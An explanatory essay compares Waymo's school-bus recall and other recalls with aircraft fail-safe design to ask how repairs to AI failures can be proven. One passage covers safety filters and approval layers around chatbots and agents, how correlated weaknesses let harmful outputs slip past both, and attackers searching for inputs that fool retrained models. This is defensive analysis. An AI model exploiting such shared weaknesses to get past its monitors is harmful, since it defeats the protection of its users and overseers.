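*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. The cars kept passing school buses after the repair, but the record does not yet establish that the original fault survived.

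### Limits and layers around the model

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo used a cruder kind of protection, restricting when or where its cars drove. NHTSA says one fault could make the cars slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. Before it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and changed its maps. Another fault could make the cars enter closed construction zones on freeways at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

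A limit of this kind works even if nobody has explained the fault, because it keeps the system away from the conditions in which the fault appears. BOAC's decision to stop its Comet flights worked the same way. But customers lose the service, which gives a company a reason to lift the limit early or never impose it. Austin's schools had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software changes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

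Developers of chatbots and agents also put protective layers around their models. A second model may screen requests and answers, a person may have to approve risky actions, or the developer may cut off internet access. These layers resemble the backup parts of a fail-safe structure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 50. If the two fail independently, one request in 50,000 ends in harm. But if the inputs that mislead the model also tend to mislead the filter, and the filter therefore misses half of the harmful answers, one request in 2,000 ends in harm.

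Independent backups are harder to build for models than for aircraft structures. An aircraft designer can put a second beam beside the first and calculate the load each will carry. Two models trained on similar data may share weaknesses that nobody has measured. For example, the same altered images have fooled separately trained networks. A filter built by different methods, or a simple rule that blocks certain actions, should share fewer weaknesses with the model it guards.

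The layer also has to be able to prevent an accident on its own. On 12 January the car had already stopped and the safe choice was to stay put, but one wrong answer from a human assistant was enough to set it moving. A fail-safe design would have kept the car stopped unless the software and the assistant both judged the bus to be inactive. Waymo's cars would then sometimes have waited a long time behind parked buses, which is presumably why the company gave the assistant so much authority.

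### Repairs with a wider reach

Some classes of AI failure have become much less common. Anthropic removed the three faults in its serving software, although these were in ordinary code. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's figures of 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries. School Bus Fleet notes that human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of school bus violations in Austin, though they also far outnumber Waymo's cars. Waymo's figures help to put the school bus fault in proportion, but they don't measure the effect of any repair, because they compare its cars with human drivers and not with earlier versions of the same cars.

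Hallucination is a better candidate for a repair that covers a whole class of failures. Kalai and colleagues traced part of the problem to scoring that rewards guessing. If a right answer instead gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8, so "I don't know", which scores zero, is the better choice. Training and evaluating models this way would discourage guessing on every subject, including untested ones.

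This is the closest AI equivalent of lowering the general stress, because it changes a condition that contributes to many separate errors. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and had a low error rate, which is some evidence that the remedy can work. But it depends on the model being able to estimate fairly well when it is likely to be wrong. It doesn't prevent errors that the model makes with high confidence, and it leaves users with fewer answers.

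### Why a repair has to be shown again

The cabin of a Comet 4 delivered in 1958 kept its shape and thickness for years. Cracks could still grow in it, so operators had to inspect it, but nobody replaced the design. Every safe Comet 4 flight therefore added to the evidence that the redesign had worked.

Waymo began replacing its 20 August release after eleven weeks and installed the update on more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks, whereas De Havilland needed years to put a redesigned Comet into service. Frequent software releases make repairs faster but make it harder to prove that they work. To be 95 per cent confident that a car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a tester needs about 3,000 encounters in a row without a failure. If a new release arrives before the cars have met that many buses, the earlier encounters count only to the extent that the new software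 behaves like the old. The August release showed that it may not, because a change to prediction exposed a fault in a feature that nobody had changed.

Developers can save every situation in which a system has failed and replay them all on each new version before releasing it, which no aircraft maker could do with past flights. A replay can catch the return of a known fault, but it is less useful against a new fault with the same result, such as the mistaken answer from Michigan.

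The same holds for adversarial training. The protection is in one set of weights, so a developer who trains a new model has to repeat the process, and an attacker can search for changes to the input that fool the new model. Developers can reuse the training method, the collection of old failures and the rules for testing.

Aircraft makers also have to prove each new type, as de Havilland did with the Trident. But new airliners appear years apart, and what engineers learned about stress and fatigue life on one type still holds for the next. AI developers have to repeat the proof every few months, and a regulator needs figures for each version to check it. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running at each incident. If Waymo also matched the encounters to software versions,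 NHTSA could calculate a failure rate for every release and see whether the repair had lasted.
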